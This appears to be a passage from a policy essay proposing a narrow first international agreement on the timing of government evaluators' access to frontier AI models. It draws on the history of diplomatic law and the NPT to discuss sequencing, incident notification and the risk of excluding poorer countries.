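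If states called a conference in December 2027, at the end of Britain's G20 presidency, and followed the Vienna Convention's timetable, the treaty would enter into force in about April 2032. Legislation isn't always quicker. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its access powers until August 2026.

Counting model releases makes the slow routes look slightly worse than they are, since a rule on notice or vetting needn't change with each release. How evaluators are protected in the meantime matters more. Custom protected diplomats while they waited for the Vienna Convention, but evaluators outside the EU have mostly goodwill to rely on while they wait for a treaty. Even people who want a convention eventually therefore have reason to want something smaller first.

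### One narrow rule first

In 1815 eight powers settled a dispute over how to rank ambassadors and left the rest of diplomatic law unchanged. The September 2026 dispute over AISI was also about who got access first. A first agreement on access could be limited to that question and give the host a fixed head start, as in the illustrative clauses. The United States would still go first, as it insists, Britain would know when it would get access, and the parties could check the dates.

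Such a rule would not specify how much evaluators get to see, so a host could meet the timetable and still show them almost nothing. That may be tolerable as a first step, because when AISI has had access, it has often been fairly deep, and the dispute in September was about timing.

Another option is for the United States and China to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed a dialogue for doing this in September, according to Curi. The Paris signatories and Burnham also want better incident reporting. Notifications reveal little about how a model works, so governments should find them easier to agree on than visits. But each government would decide for itself which incidents were serious enough to report, and neither could easily tell if the other had hidden one. Notifications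 also wouldn't give evaluators any access, so they would be more useful as a separate agreement between Washington and Beijing than as the first stage of an access treaty.

Hurel and Stauffacher both want work on common terms and methods to start without waiting for a binding agreement, and a rule on who goes first could accompany that work. The parties might next set up a joint team and accept its results, and then negotiate a convention. Its drafters would by then have a few years of practice to codify, just as the drafters of the 1961 convention codified existing practice.

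A limited first agreement could delay a broader one. States settled the order of precedence among diplomats in 1815, but took another 146 years to agree on the other main rules of diplomacy. Once they had resolved the dispute that bothered them most, they had little reason to go on. Britain might similarly lose interest in other countries' access to frontier models once it had a guaranteed place in the queue. A first agreement should therefore include a date for negotiating the next one.

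### How a first agreement could shut others out

Britain may already have less reason than other countries to want new rules. In *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, Wingate (2026) reported pressure on the government to sign the Finnish call, which it had not yet done. Seven weeks later it signed the Paris Declaration, which lets developers continue their existing arrangements, and Britain's are better than almost any other country's. The government may have had other motives, such as staying close to Washington, but the effect on countries that have no access yet would be much the same.

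Unclear criteria would make this worse. Hurel points out that "trusted partner" is a political label used in place of a technical one. If the members published what they expected of an evaluator, such as vetted staff and live monitoring of tests, Kenya could work towards meeting those requirements, which it can't do if partners are chosen because the White House likes them.

A closed list of members would be harder to undo. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes only states that exploded a device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, and that group has stayed at five. The other members were promised help with peaceful nuclear technology in return, but Stauffacher notes that many people in the Global South think the treaty has under-delivered on that promise. On this view, most nations will reject rules on extreme AI risks if the countries with the technology seem to be "pulling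 up the ladder behind them".

Cost can also keep countries out. Even a basic audit may cost several hundred thousand dollars, and Stauffacher reports that many developing countries lack the resources to take part in setting standards. The tests could also be less thorough, because institutes in a few rich countries may not think to check how a model behaves in Swahili.

Countries outside the club will use open models or build their own. Hurel describes regional models such as Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia. Even in Britain, a group that includes BAE Systems has announced plans for a sovereign frontier model. A government that has built its policy around models it can download has less to gain from joining an access treaty later.

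The first agreement could add new members by having them take turns on the joint team. Giving each one a separate login would multiply the risk of a leak. Non-members could receive the team's conclusions. The agreement could expire after three years unless the parties had admitted every applicant that met the published criteria. Members who valued their access would then have a reason to let others in, though a host that no longer wanted to give others access could let the agreement expire.
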